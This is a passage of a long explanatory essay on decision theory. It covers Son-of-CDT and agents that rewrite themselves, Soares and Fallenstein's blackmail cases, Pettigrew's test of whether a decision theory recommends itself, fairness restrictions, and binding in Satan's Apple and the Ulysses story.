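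Some readers hope that a CDT agent could get further than this by making broader commitments. In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dweomite imagines two firm believers in CDT who decide to precommit immediately to one-boxing, then extend the commitment to every problem of the same kind, and arrive at something close to MIRI's theories without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, replied that the pair would still take both boxes whenever the prediction was based on them as they were before their conversation, even if the predictor could foresee how the conversation would end. Vladimir Nesov, also commenting, suggested that a CDT agent's values change over time, as it stops caring about whatever its actions can no longer affect. Becoming Son-of-CDT prevents further losses of this kind but doesn't restore the values the agent has already lost.

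### Why the cut-off is not a time of day

Son-of-CDT treats a prediction as under its control if the prediction depends causally on the rewrite. "Before 7 a.m." is only an approximate cut-off, because a prediction can come after the rewrite without depending on it. Suppose the predictor saves a copy of the agent's code at 6:59, runs it at noon, and fills the box at one o'clock. Her prediction would have been the same however the agent had rewritten itself at 7 a.m., so Son-of-CDT takes both boxes. If she had instead watched the new agent at work all morning and reached the same prediction, Son-of-CDT would take only one box.

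Distance can also separate the two standards. If a copy is too far away for any signal from the rewrite to reach it before it acts, its move doesn't depend causally on the rewrite, however late that move comes. Arbital's short entry *Son of CDT* accordingly states that Son-of-CDT acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. FDT drops the causal condition.

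Son-of-CDT also keeps the original cut-off when it builds further agents, whereas plain CDT would have moved it forward at every step. Suppose Son-of-CDT creates a successor at noon, after a predictor has scanned it at 10 a.m. If the successor moved the cut-off to noon, it would treat the 10 a.m. prediction as fixed and take both boxes. A predictor who foresaw this would leave the box empty. The rewrite at 7 a.m. could have prevented that loss, so a well-designed Son-of-CDT builds successors that keep the original cut-off. According to Arbital, all of its descendants care whether a predictor's knowledge of them is downstream of the moment when the CDT agent first wrote code.

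### Blackmailers who have read the code

The agent's remaining causal reasoning can cost it a million dollars in a problem with an imaginary predictor. Soares and Fallenstein think this weakness is more serious than that example may suggest, because anyone with access to the agent's original code could exploit it. They show this with two cases of blackmail.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, an AI agent has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher, known to be honest, can perfectly predict a system's behaviour once he has its source code. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus would stay dormant for a day after its release, and the agent could stop it only by wiring him $100 million within that day. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

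Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse to pay loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code will see the advantage of becoming an agent that refuses. The rewrite would change the code he is going to read, so it is worth up to $100 million.

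In Retro Blackmail, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher has obtained its original code but before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows about this chance and allows for it in his prediction. If the agent would use the chance to become a refuser, he can work that out from the original code, and he will not release the virus.

A CDT agent declines the patch. Let *d* be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. His decision depends on code he already has, so the agent treats *d* as fixed. Without the patch, it expects to lose *d* × $100 million. With the patch, it would refuse to pay and expect to lose *d* × $150 million, which is *d* × $50 million more.

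The agent can reach the same conclusion without numbers by applying the two-boxer's dominance argument to the rewrite. If the version of itself that the researcher is reasoning about will accept the patch, no virus is coming and the patch is unnecessary. If that version will decline, the virus is coming and the agent is better off being able to pay.

If the agent is sure that the version in the researcher's calculation will decline the patch, *d* is 1 and staying unpatched is worth $50 million to it. Soares and Fallenstein therefore say that it could even be willing to pay $49 million to prevent the patch. An agent that expected the simulated version to choose as it does would instead associate accepting the patch with no virus and no loss, and declining it with paying $100 million.

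The table gives each agent's loss, in millions of dollars. In the Counterfactual Blackmail row, any chance to rewrite comes before the researcher obtains the code.

| Case | CDT agent that cannot rewrite itself | CDT agent that can | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Retro Blackmail | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In Soares and Fallenstein's account, the CDT agent refuses the patch even before the researcher has seen any code, because a retro-blackmailer works from the agent's *original* code, which no later rewrite can change. Even a rewrite at the agent's first moment of operation would come too late. Its programmer, however, writes the original code. If she foresees this sort of blackmail, CDT recommends that she build an agent that refuses to pay, although a CDT agent would never make that change to itself.

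Soares and Fallenstein use the two cases to respond to an objection to working on decision theory at all. The objection is that an intelligent system would have reasons to improve how it makes decisions, so programmers could perhaps start it with CDT and let it make the improvements itself. They reply that the system would get better at hitting its current optimization target but would not, by default, replace that target with a better one.

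The question of whether the agent in Retro Blackmail reasons badly repeats the old dispute over Newcomb's problem. A causalist can say that no act available to the agent would have stopped the virus, and that it was unlucky to start with code that attracts blackmailers. She can still accept that a designer who wants a system that doesn't pay retro-blackmailers can't rely on a CDT agent to turn itself into one.

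### Voters who grew up together

The cut-off is easy to apply to a copy made at a known moment, but correlations between people build up gradually, and advocates of the idea have disagreed about what Son-of-CDT would do in such cases. Voting is the usual example. Arbital describes an election in which Kodos beats Kang by 50,833 votes to 50,220. A CDT voter reasons that voting for Kang would have brought his total to 50,221 and changed nothing else. A voter who follows logical decision theory also counts the votes of people who reason enough like her to make the same decision.

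In his exchange with Ben Garfinkel, Rob Bensinger imagined someone who becomes a Son-of-CDT agent at age 20. She will coordinate with other voters to the extent that they think alike because they spent time together in the summer after her 20th birthday and their views on voting converged. She won't coordinate because of earlier similarities, such as those from spending the previous summer together, growing up with the same teachers or belonging to the same species. Bensinger saw no principled reason to draw the line at her birthday, and it is there only because she started out with CDT.

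Garfinkel doubted that she would use any of these correlations, since modifying only herself would not get the others to vote. Bensinger answered that a rewrite does affect copies made after it, and proposed treating the voters as noisy copies.

The causal standard gives an answer between the two. A later copy inherits the rewritten code, but a friend inherits nothing unless the agent passes it on. If she spent the summer persuading her friends to think about voting as she now does, her rewrite affected how they will vote, and Son-of-CDT should take that into account. If they all came to agree because they read the same book, the correlation arose after the rewrite but doesn't depend on it, so Son-of-CDT should ignore it. Bensinger's dates therefore include too many correlations, while Garfinkel's remark leaves out those that come from the agent's own influence.

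Bensinger's more exact version has a further problem. Each of ten agents can stay home and watch a film, for a small but certain benefit, or vote, which is worth more if the other nine vote too. A plain CDT agent will also vote if it is confident enough that the others will. The example would tell the theories apart only if staying home were better for each agent whatever the others did, as defecting is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

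### Would it simply build an FDT agent?

Some people find it implausible that a CDT agent would design anything as awkward as Son-of-CDT. They argue that a CDT agent that wants money should hand over to an FDT agent instead, because FDT agents earn more in Newcomb-like problems no matter when the prediction was made.

The argument compares the average earnings of two kinds of agent, but a CDT agent compares the effects of two acts. Suppose the predictor filled the box after reading the old code. Handing over to an FDT agent then earns $1,000 less than handing over to an agent that makes an exception for such cases, so the CDT agent prefers the successor with the exception. If the predictor will read the code again after the handover and refill the box, her prediction depends on the handover, and Son-of-CDT would take one box, as the FDT agent would.

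The agent might still choose plain FDT if an exception for old predictions costs too much. The agent has to write the exception into its successor, which then has to find out where each prediction came from. Suppose this costs *c* dollars in all and the agent expects *n* Newcomb problems with old predictions. According to CDT, a plain FDT successor would lose $1,000 × *n* on these problems, so the agent should leave the exception out if *c* is greater than that. An agent that expects few such problems might well build FDT. One that expects retro-blackmailers has much more reason to include the exception, because according to CDT each refusal to pay after the virus is out loses $50 million.

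The successor may also be unable to tell which code a predictor has read. Let *q* be the probability, at the time of the rewrite, that she will read the new code. Becoming a one-boxer in all cases then gains *q* × $979,000 and loses (1 − *q*) × $1,000, so it is worthwhile if *q* is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. In practice such a successor would take one box almost every time. For blackmail, the rewrite is worthwhile only if *q* is above one third. Being a refuser saves $100 million if the researcher reads the new code, but costs an extra $50 million if he has the old code and is certain to release the virus.

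What a CDT agent becomes can also depend on what other agents reward. Carlsmith remarks that it can be rational to change oneself into "any old thing" if powerful beings reward it. If a superintelligence will give someone millions for believing that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief may be worth it, but the reward doesn't make the belief true. Similarly, a CDT agent might make itself choose options alphabetically if enough people rewarded agents that choose that way. The standard account of Son-of-CDT assumes that others respond only to what the agent does or would do. Carlsmith concludes that an incentive to adopt a procedure is weak evidence that the procedure is rational, unless the procedure's advantages hold across many situations or the problems are fair.

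### Whether anyone can predict an agent across the rewrite

The cut-off disadvantages an agent only if someone can work out from its old code what it will do after it has changed. Suppose a predictor can tell that a CDT agent would take both boxes and an FDT agent would take one, but can't tell which of them the agent will become. Then the agent's choice of procedure doesn't indicate what she predicted, so it gains nothing by becoming a one-boxer on her account, even by the standards of EDT or FDT. Son-of-CDT and FDT therefore differ only over predictors who can foresee what the agent will become.

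Such a predictor need not be perfect. A blackmailer who cared only about his average return would release the virus if the agent's probability of paying, *r*, were above 60%, because 100*r* would then exceed 150(1 − *r*). The cautious researcher in the story would want more certainty. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an artificial agent may have to deal with its own programmers, who know its workings intimately, and they suppose, for example, that the programmers can predict it with 90% accuracy.

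An agent that has spent years learning and rewriting itself sounds much harder to predict. CDT agents might be easier if they all tend to become the same thing, because an opponent would then only have to know that an agent started out with CDT. Arbital uses the Ultimatum Game to illustrate the value of such knowledge. One player proposes a way to split $10, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. A CDT agent will accept $1, since that is better than nothing. When the players know each other's code, an agent using logical decision theory therefore gets $9 from a CDT agent, whichever of them makes the proposal. A Son-of-CDT agent will also take the $1 if its opponent settled on the demand after studying the agent's old CDT code, because it will regard that demand as fixed.

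Son-of-CDT has some ways to avoid being exploited. It could hide its origins, or leave opponents unsure of them, so that they had to judge it by its present behaviour, which the rewrite did affect. The first very powerful system might also be able to ensure it never met an opponent capable of exploiting it. How much the cut-off matters therefore depends on who has read the code and how long they kept it, which decision theory can't determine.

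### Evidential agents rewrite themselves too

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable in a similar way, for similar reasons. They don't work through a case, but their Evidential Blackmail example can serve as a test. A wealthy AI system thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will force out the head of a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming and uses the system's code to predict perfectly whether it would pay him $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and he predicts that the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. In the message, he explains all this and asks for the money.

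An EDT agent that receives the message pays because, given the message, paying indicates no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing indicates a scandal and a loss of $150 million. A CDT agent refuses to pay because the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal.

Suppose the EDT agent can rewrite itself before any message arrives. If it remains a payer, there is a 99.6% chance that there is no scandal, in which case it gets the message and loses $100 million. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, in which case it gets no message and loses $150 million. Its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. If it becomes a refuser, it loses money only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is $0.6 million. Becoming a refuser at this stage is no evidence of a scandal, so the agent would pay up to $99.6 million for the rewrite. Once the message has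 arrived, becoming a refuser would be evidence of a scandal, and the agent would pay up to $50 million to avoid it.

The example supports the claim that EDT is unstable, though the reasons are only partly similar to those for CDT's instability. A CDT agent's verdict changes when something passes beyond its causal influence, whereas an EDT agent's verdict changes here because it has learned something. Being a refuser is no evidence about the scandal until the message arrives, and then it is conclusive.

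The two theories therefore go wrong at different moments in Retro Blackmail. If the researcher already has an EDT agent's original code but the agent has seen no virus, it will treat its decision to accept the patch as evidence that he has predicted that decision. It will then accept the patch, which a CDT agent would pay $49 million to avoid. If the EDT agent can first accept the patch only after seeing that the virus is out, it will decline, because an agent that refuses to pay the researcher would then lose $150 million, while one that pays would lose $100 million.

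## Whether a decision theory should recommend itself

CDT sometimes recommends that an agent stop using CDT, and many people take this as a sign that the theory is mistaken. Philosophers have turned this suspicion into a test, in which an agent uses its current decision theory to choose which theory to use for future decision problems, without knowing which problems it will face. The current theory is self-recommending if it permits the agent to keep using it, and self-undermining otherwise.

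The idea goes back to Brian Skyrms, who observed in 1982 that choosing a method for a sequence of decision problems is itself a decision problem, so a general enough theory should apply to it. He called such a sequence a world. A theory can recommend itself for some worlds and a rival for others.

Meacham makes the idea more exact with comprehensive strategies, which assign one of the available acts to every possible decision problem. A theory passes if the strategies its followers might carry out are among those it ranks highest. Whether it passes depends on the agent's beliefs and goals, and Meacham considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep their goals and stick to their theory. This excludes some cases where failure would mean little. Suppose a woman knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. EDT ranks "always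 bet on heads" above the strategy of an EDT follower, but only because she will choose later with worse information.

### Why expected utility theory passes

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, states the test mathematically. In his main setting, the world is in one of two states, and the agent will choose between two options. Each option has a utility between 0 and 1 in each state. The agent does not yet know these four utilities, so it spreads its credence over their possible values. It also treats the state of the world as independent of which decision problem it will face.

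The value of using a theory *T* is the utility of whatever *T* would select, averaged over states and problems:

$$V(T) = \sum_i P(s_i) \int T_D(s_i)\, d\mu(D) = \int \Big[ \sum_i P(s_i)\, T_D(s_i) \Big] d\mu(D)$$

Here *P*(*s*ᵢ) is the agent's credence in state *s*ᵢ, and *μ* gives its credences about which problem *D* it will face. *T*_D(*s*ᵢ) is the utility in that state of the option *T* selects in *D*. The second expression takes the same average in a different order. The term in brackets is the expected utility of the option selected in one problem, and expected utility theory by definition selects an option that maximizes it. No other theory can therefore have a larger bracketed term in any problem, or a larger average across problems. Ties make no difference, because tied options have the same expected utility.

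For example, Pettigrew imagines a patient who is 40% confident that he has one illness and 60% confident that he has another. The first medicine has a utility of 9 if he has the first illness and 3 if he has the second, so its expected utility is 5.4. The second has utilities of 0 and 10, so its expected utility is 6. By the patient's estimate, a rule that selects the first medicine does 0.6 worse here than expected utility theory, which selects the second. The rule can't make up the difference in other problems, because expected utility theory does at least as well in all of them.

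The proof covers Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the state of the world does not depend on the option the agent picks. Pettigrew leaves open whether the result also holds for causal and evidential versions.

### A cautious rule that fails

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets an agent give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she maintains that people who choose this way are rational. To score an option, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *R* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the score is ordinary expected utility. If *R*(*p*) = *p*², the agent is cautious. Suppose this cautious agent can have one unit of utility for certain or toss a fair coin for three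 units or nothing. It scores the toss at 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 and takes the certain unit. An expected utility maximiser would value the toss at 1.5 and take it.

Pettigrew's simplest failing case is a single bet that pays one unit if a certain state obtains. Suppose the agent squares probabilities and is 30% confident that it does. If the agent buys the bet at price *t*, the worst outcome is −*t*, and there is a 30% chance of doing one unit better. Buying therefore scores −*t* + 0.3² = −*t* + 0.09, so the agent buys at any price below 0.09.

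Suppose the agent must choose a rule before it learns the price, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For this bet, a rule is a maximum price *x*. Applying the cautious formula to the whole range of outcomes gives a score of about −0.61*x*² + 0.103*x*³, which falls as *x* rises from 0 to 1. The agent therefore prefers a lower maximum than its own.

| Rule for the bet | Maximum price | Score by the cautious rule | Expected utility |
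|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *R*(*p*) = *p*^2.1 | 0.080 | −0.0038 | 0.021 |
| *R*(*p*) = *p*², the agent's own rule | 0.090 | −0.0049 | 0.023 |
| Ordinary expected utility | 0.300 | −0.0521 | 0.045 |

The reversal happens because squaring shrinks small probabilities more than large ones. Once the agent knows the price, its chance of winning is 30%, which gets a weight of 9%. Before it knows the price, it has only a 9% chance of buying and a 2.7% chance of winning, and the chance of winning gets a weight of 0.07%. But its 6.3% chance of losing gets a weight of about 12%. As the last column shows, an agent maximising ordinary expected utility has no such conflict, because its own maximum of 0.30 does best by its own standard.

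Pettigrew finds that an agent with exponent 2 prefers exponent 2.1, which is slightly more cautious, under several distributions over the price. In the broader setting, where all four utilities are unknown and equally likely to take any value, the same agent prefers less cautious exponents, between 1.2 and 2. An agent with exponent 0.5, who overweights good outcomes, prefers exponents between 0.5 and about 1.1, a range that includes ordinary expected utility theory. Whether an agent wants to become more or less cautious therefore depends on the problems it expects.

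He tested exponents from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and only an exponent of 1, which is ordinary expected utility, recommended itself. He has no proof that every other risk function fails. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek state that the result holds for some ways of being uncertain about which decisions lie ahead. This is weaker than claiming that risk-sensitive theories always undermine themselves, but it still leaves defenders of these theories with cases to explain.

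Pettigrew also tests six theories for agents whose credences are ranges rather than exact numbers. Only one recommends itself for every range, and it has the agent behave as if its credence were the midpoint of the range.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A theory that permits every option also permits itself. Even the alphabetical rule from Yudkowsky and Soares would select itself over causal and evidential decision theory. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best, passes almost as easily. In Pettigrew's setting both options might be worth 0 in the actual state, so every theory has the same worst outcome and Maximin permits itself.

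### Pettigrew's case against self-undermining theories

A better-known fault of maximin is that, applied to one choice at a time, it can leave an agent with less than it could have guaranteed itself. Suppose an agent must choose between one certain unit and a gamble that pays three if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. It must then choose between another certain unit and a gamble that pays three if tomorrow is dry and nothing if it rains. Maximin selects the certain unit both times, for a total of two, but taking both gambles would have brought three whatever the weather.

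Pettigrew doesn't think such examples refute a theory, because a tool that performs badly in one situation may make up for it in others. A University of Oxford lecture handout describes an agent who cubes probabilities. One sequence of bets exploits this agent, but when the agent also considers a second sequence it might face, it prefers its own strategy of declining every bet. Deciding whether the good performance outweighs the bad requires weighing situations against each other, which is what a decision theory does. Using a rival theory would beg the question, so Pettigrew uses the theory under assessment.

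Pettigrew also has a more direct argument. Suppose a self-undermining theory is correct, so that the options it permits are exactly the rational ones. Then using it is irrational, because that is one of its verdicts. But it could hardly be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct, so the theory isn't correct. He assumes that an agent who uses a theory picks one of the options it permits, which rules out the reply that a correct theory could be too complicated to use.

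Neither argument relies on a sequence of bets. In Pettigrew's cases, a single choice of theory is enough to produce the conflict. This matters because some philosophers regard a person at different times as something like different people, and don't think any of these people is irrational just because they lose money between them.

The direct argument also needs the assumption that using a theory matters only through the options it leads the agent to pick. That fails if people punish or reward the agent for using the theory, and punishment can make the theory unwise to use even though all its verdicts are correct. Pettigrew's formula builds in the assumption by giving the states the same probabilities whichever theory the agent adopts.

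### When the world responds to the theory

CDT agrees with Savage's theory in Pettigrew's setting, since the agent's choice there has no effect on the state of the world. It therefore passes. In Newcomb's problem, the states are a full box and an empty one, and adopting a theory before the prediction affects which of them obtains, so the proof no longer applies. The formula now needs a separate probability for each theory:

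$$V(T) = \sum_i P_T(s_i)\, T(s_i)$$

If a full box were equally likely under both theories, CDT would yield $1,000 more than a one-boxing theory. With the 99% predictor, the probability of a full box is 0.01 under CDT and 0.99 under the one-boxing theory. The one-boxing theory therefore has an expected payoff $979,000 higher, which leads a CDT agent to rewrite itself.

After the prediction, CDT recommends itself again for that problem. Meacham describes a version in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born, so CDT recommends itself throughout the agent's life. Yet if the predictor is good, the agent can expect only about $1,000. A theory can therefore recommend itself in a problem where its users end up poorer than a rival's.

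EDT has a similar difficulty when both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. An agent that always took one box would usually get the million. If an agent uses EDT to compare the two strategies before it looks in the boxes, it will therefore rank always taking one box above following EDT.

Either theory can fail without a predictor. In Satan's Apple, a case that Meacham takes from the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, within two minutes. The first piece is worth half a unit of utility to her, the second a quarter, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses ten units. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so CDT recommends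 taking every one, and she ends up at −9. A rule of stopping after a hundred pieces would bring her almost a full unit, and CDT ranks that rule higher. CDT fails here because it evaluates each choice separately, while adopting a theory settles all of them together. Pettigrew's main setting avoids this by having the agent face only one further choice.

### An argument for functional decision theory

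Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory "to endorse its own use", and they count it against causal decision theory (CDT) that it does not. They credit CDT with the ability to recognise its own flaws, but think this makes it a poor candidate for the theory of rational choice. They also report that the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that CDT does not endorse itself, and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision procedure "rational" only if the best theory of rational action endorses it.

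They believe FDT does better, and illustrate this with a blackmailer who can run a program that will publish damaging information about herself and the agent. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000, and only a payment of $1,000 would stop the program. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. An FDT agent, which refuses, therefore loses $900 on average, while an agent that pays loses $1,000. If an FDT agent received the blackmailer's letter and could switch temporarily to CDT in order to pay, FDT would recommend against switching, because the blackmailer targets agents she predicts would switch and pay.

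Each theory has to meet only its own standard in this test, and by FDT's standard the agent is right not to switch, even though a causalist will object that the letter has already arrived. CDT fails by its own standard when the agent can still influence a prediction. The argument from self-endorsement therefore doesn't depend on one-boxing being rational, an advantage over comparing how much money people make. But it does depend on failing the test being a serious fault, and FDT also fails in some environments.

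### Environments that punish a theory

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a "mind police" case in which a powerful being destroys any agent that it judges to be using decision theory X, where X can be any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give a milder example, a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts follows EDT, and concede that no decision theory does best in every setting.

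Such cases also affect whether a theory recommends itself. Suppose an FDT agent expects to gain $10,000 over its life by keeping FDT rather than changing to EDT. FDT recommends the change if the agent thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the mind reader will examine it afterward, and recommends keeping FDT if the agent thinks the chance is lower. The test therefore can't reasonably require a theory to recommend itself whatever the agent believes about its environment, since any theory that takes such payments into account would fail. Meacham's standard is weaker. He considers it a good feature of a theory that it recommends itself from a wide variety of perspectives, which leaves open how wide the variety should be and which perspectives count.

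Yudkowsky and Soares answer by restricting the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair, but the mind reader's offer is not, because the mind reader pays for a way of deciding. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, and believe it is reflectively stable in fair problems, meaning that an FDT agent would not want to replace FDT.

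An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows why fairness is hard to define formally. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent is always punished, while agents using other theories might not be. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair to FDT. They suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to match up problems like this.

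### Is the restriction neutral?

Ruling out payments for deciding in a particular way treats all theories alike, because it excludes bribes for using FDT as well as bribes for using EDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares also count payments for *predicted* acts as fair, and those are the payments CDT and FDT disagree about. A causalist could use a narrower definition, on which a problem is fair only if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on anyone's forecast of it. The table shows how the results change with the definition for an agent that chooses its theory before any prediction is made and then faces a single choice.

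| What the outcome responds to | Does CDT recommend itself? | Does FDT recommend itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The act alone | Yes | Yes |
| A prediction of the act, as in Newcomb's problem | No | Yes |
| The theory used | Not if the penalty is large enough | Not if the penalty is large enough |

On the narrower definition both theories pass. On Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, only FDT does.

They defend their line by saying that agents can choose how they act but may not be able to choose their decision procedure. That explains why it would be unfair to blame an ordinary CDT agent for running CDT. The argument works less well for the self-recommendation test, where the agent is choosing a procedure. An agent that hears of the mind police in time can avoid them by changing its theory, just as a CDT agent that hears of Newcomb's predictor in time can get the million by becoming a one-boxer.

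Another reason to exclude the mind reader is that her preference for a theory isn't evidence of how good the theory is for making decisions. This seems right, and it is a better reason. But a two-boxer thinks the same about Newcomb's predictor, and takes her payments as evidence only of what she wanted to reward. To answer the two-boxer, a defender of FDT has to argue that an accurate prediction depends on the agent's decision in a way that matters for rational choice. The restriction to fair problems relies on that claim and so can't be used to establish it.

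### A false theory or an unwise one to run

If a theory fails the test, it may be false as a criterion of rightness, or it may only be unwise to use as a decision procedure. The mind police example shows that a theory can be unwise to use without being false. If the police destroy everyone who uses expected utility theory, people should stop using it, but its recommendation about which medicine to take may still be correct.

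Pettigrew's risk-sensitive agents give the best case for the stronger conclusion, because nobody in his setting responds to which theory an agent uses. Suppose an agent who squares probabilities is offered a bet for 0.085. Once it knows the price, its theory recommends buying. Before it knows the price, the same theory recommends a rule of paying at most 0.080, under which it would refuse. The bet is the same in both cases, and refusing has no side benefits. A defender of the theory can reply that attitudes to risk apply to the whole gamble an agent faces, which is different before it knows the price. The defender then has to explain why a rational agent should make a purchase it would earlier have paid to rule out.

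In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can treat the million as a benefit of adopting a one-boxing theory rather than of taking one box. She can then conclude that CDT is unwise to adopt in that situation but correct about the act. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the prediction depends on the decision itself, so the million should also count when assessing the act. If they are right about that dependence, CDT is wrong about the act whether or not it recommends itself.

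## Commitment as an extra option or as a trait of the agent

In Satan's Apple, Eve accepts every piece because no single piece makes the difference between keeping and losing Eden. With Meacham's numbers, she ends up at −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her at 0. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne present the case in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) and argue that an agent can be ruined in this way and still be perfectly rational.

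If Eve had to pick her whole set of pieces at once, the argument for taking each piece would fail. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her choice to dressing for a party from a finite wardrobe. If one pair of trousers goes best with everything else, the best outfit includes them, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. But Eve has no best set, since she can improve any finite set by adding one more piece. She should settle for some large finite number.

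When the offers come one at a time, the right choice depends on how Eve thinks it will influence her later choices. If she is confident that taking the first piece would lead her to take them all, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. This reasoning holds only if the influence is extremely reliable. If refusing the first piece still left a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others, she would almost certainly accept infinitely many, because infinitely many offers would remain.

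If Eve is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, CDT requires her to take every piece. A plan to stop after a million doesn't help, because the next piece will still look worth taking. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this conclusion and try to make it more palatable by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others decide, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The other advisors should reason the same way, so Eve loses Eden even though none of them made a mistake.

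They also reject the idea that Eve's sequence of choices could be irrational even though each choice is rational. They argue that people face one decision at a time, so a norm for whole sequences could not motivate anyone. Eve's problem is instead that she cannot bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to a course of action. This ability is well known to help people who expect their values to change, such as Ulysses sailing towards the Sirens, but Eve needs it even though her values stay the same throughout.

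*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later discussion of the case, points out that agents like Eve are open to a money pump, a series of individually attractive trades that leaves them poorer. Philosophers usually take this vulnerability as a sign of irrational preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect of that kind.

### Extra acts and resolve

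Meacham generalises the verdict on Eve into what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Without a restriction, the principle would excuse a rule of maximising expected utility when one can bind oneself and minimising it when one can't. Meacham therefore suggests limiting the principle to rules that depend only on the agent's utilities, current credences and available acts.

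He finds two ways to understand binding. An agent might have additional acts, each leading straight to the outcome of some plan. Alternatively, it might have the resolve to carry out whatever it plans. Binding is part of the agent's situation in the first case and a trait of the agent in the second. To make the idea of additional acts exact, Meacham combines his comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem, with three further definitions:

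- A decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, its utilities and the acts available to it.
- A decision tree branches out from a single starting node. Each node has a decision problem, and each act available there has its own arrow leading onward.
- The binding closure of a tree adds to every node one binding act for each comprehensive strategy. The binding act has the outcome that the agent would have reached from that node by following the strategy.

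The story of Ulysses can be represented as a small decision tree. At the first node, he chooses between a long, safe route and a short one past the Sirens. If he takes the short route, he reaches a second node, where he can sail on or steer for the rocks. At the first node, he values the long route at 0, a safe passage by the short route at 2, and a wreck at −10. By the second node, the song has changed his utilities, so steering for the rocks looks best to him. If he cannot bind himself, he takes the long route because he foresees this change.

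Comprehensive strategies also cover problems that Ulysses won't meet, but only what they prescribe at these two nodes matters. The closure therefore gives him four distinct binding acts at the first node, in addition to his two ordinary ones.

| Act at the first node | What follows | Value at the first node |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | Safe passage | 0 |
| Take the short route | He hears the song and steers for the rocks | −10 |
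| Bind to "long route; sail on if the song is heard" | Safe passage | 0 |
| Bind to "long route; steer for the rocks if the song is heard" | Safe passage | 0 |
| Bind to "short route, then sail on" | Safe, shorter passage | 2 |
| Bind to "short route, then steer for the rocks" | Wreck | −10 |

The closure also adds binding acts at the second node, but they only duplicate the choices Ulysses already has there. With the closure available, standard decision theory implies that he should bind himself at the first node to taking the short route and sailing on, which is worth 2 instead of 0.

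Now suppose Ulysses has resolve instead of these extra acts, and always does what standard decision theory recommends. Once he hears the song, the theory recommends steering for the rocks, because it uses his current utilities. Sailing on as planned would violate the theory. So an agent that always obeys it can carry out only the plans it would have followed without any special resolve, and Ulysses still has to take the long route. The same is true of Eve if she resolves to stop after a hundred pieces, since the theory recommends taking the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues claim that binding helps agents who follow standard decision theory, so Meacham concludes that by binding they must mean extra acts.

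Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast. This is partial binding in Meacham's terms, because it settles what Ulysses does if he hears the song but leaves his choice of route open. Meacham acknowledges that a strong-willed person's decision could also be described as an act that leads directly to the outcome of her plan, which would make her willpower an option in the decision tree. Self-modification can be described both as an option and as a trait, since the rewrite is an extra act for the original agent and the new way of deciding is a trait of its successor.

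### What the Binding Principle would excuse

The principle would excuse the result in Satan's Apple, since Eve could bind herself to some finite number of pieces. It would also change the argument that one-boxers are right because they end up richer. One causalist reply is that EDT makes people poor in other cases, such as the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. But an EDT agent that could bind itself before looking would commit to taking one box and would probably get the million. It ends up poor only when it can't bind itself, so under the principle that doesn't count against EDT.

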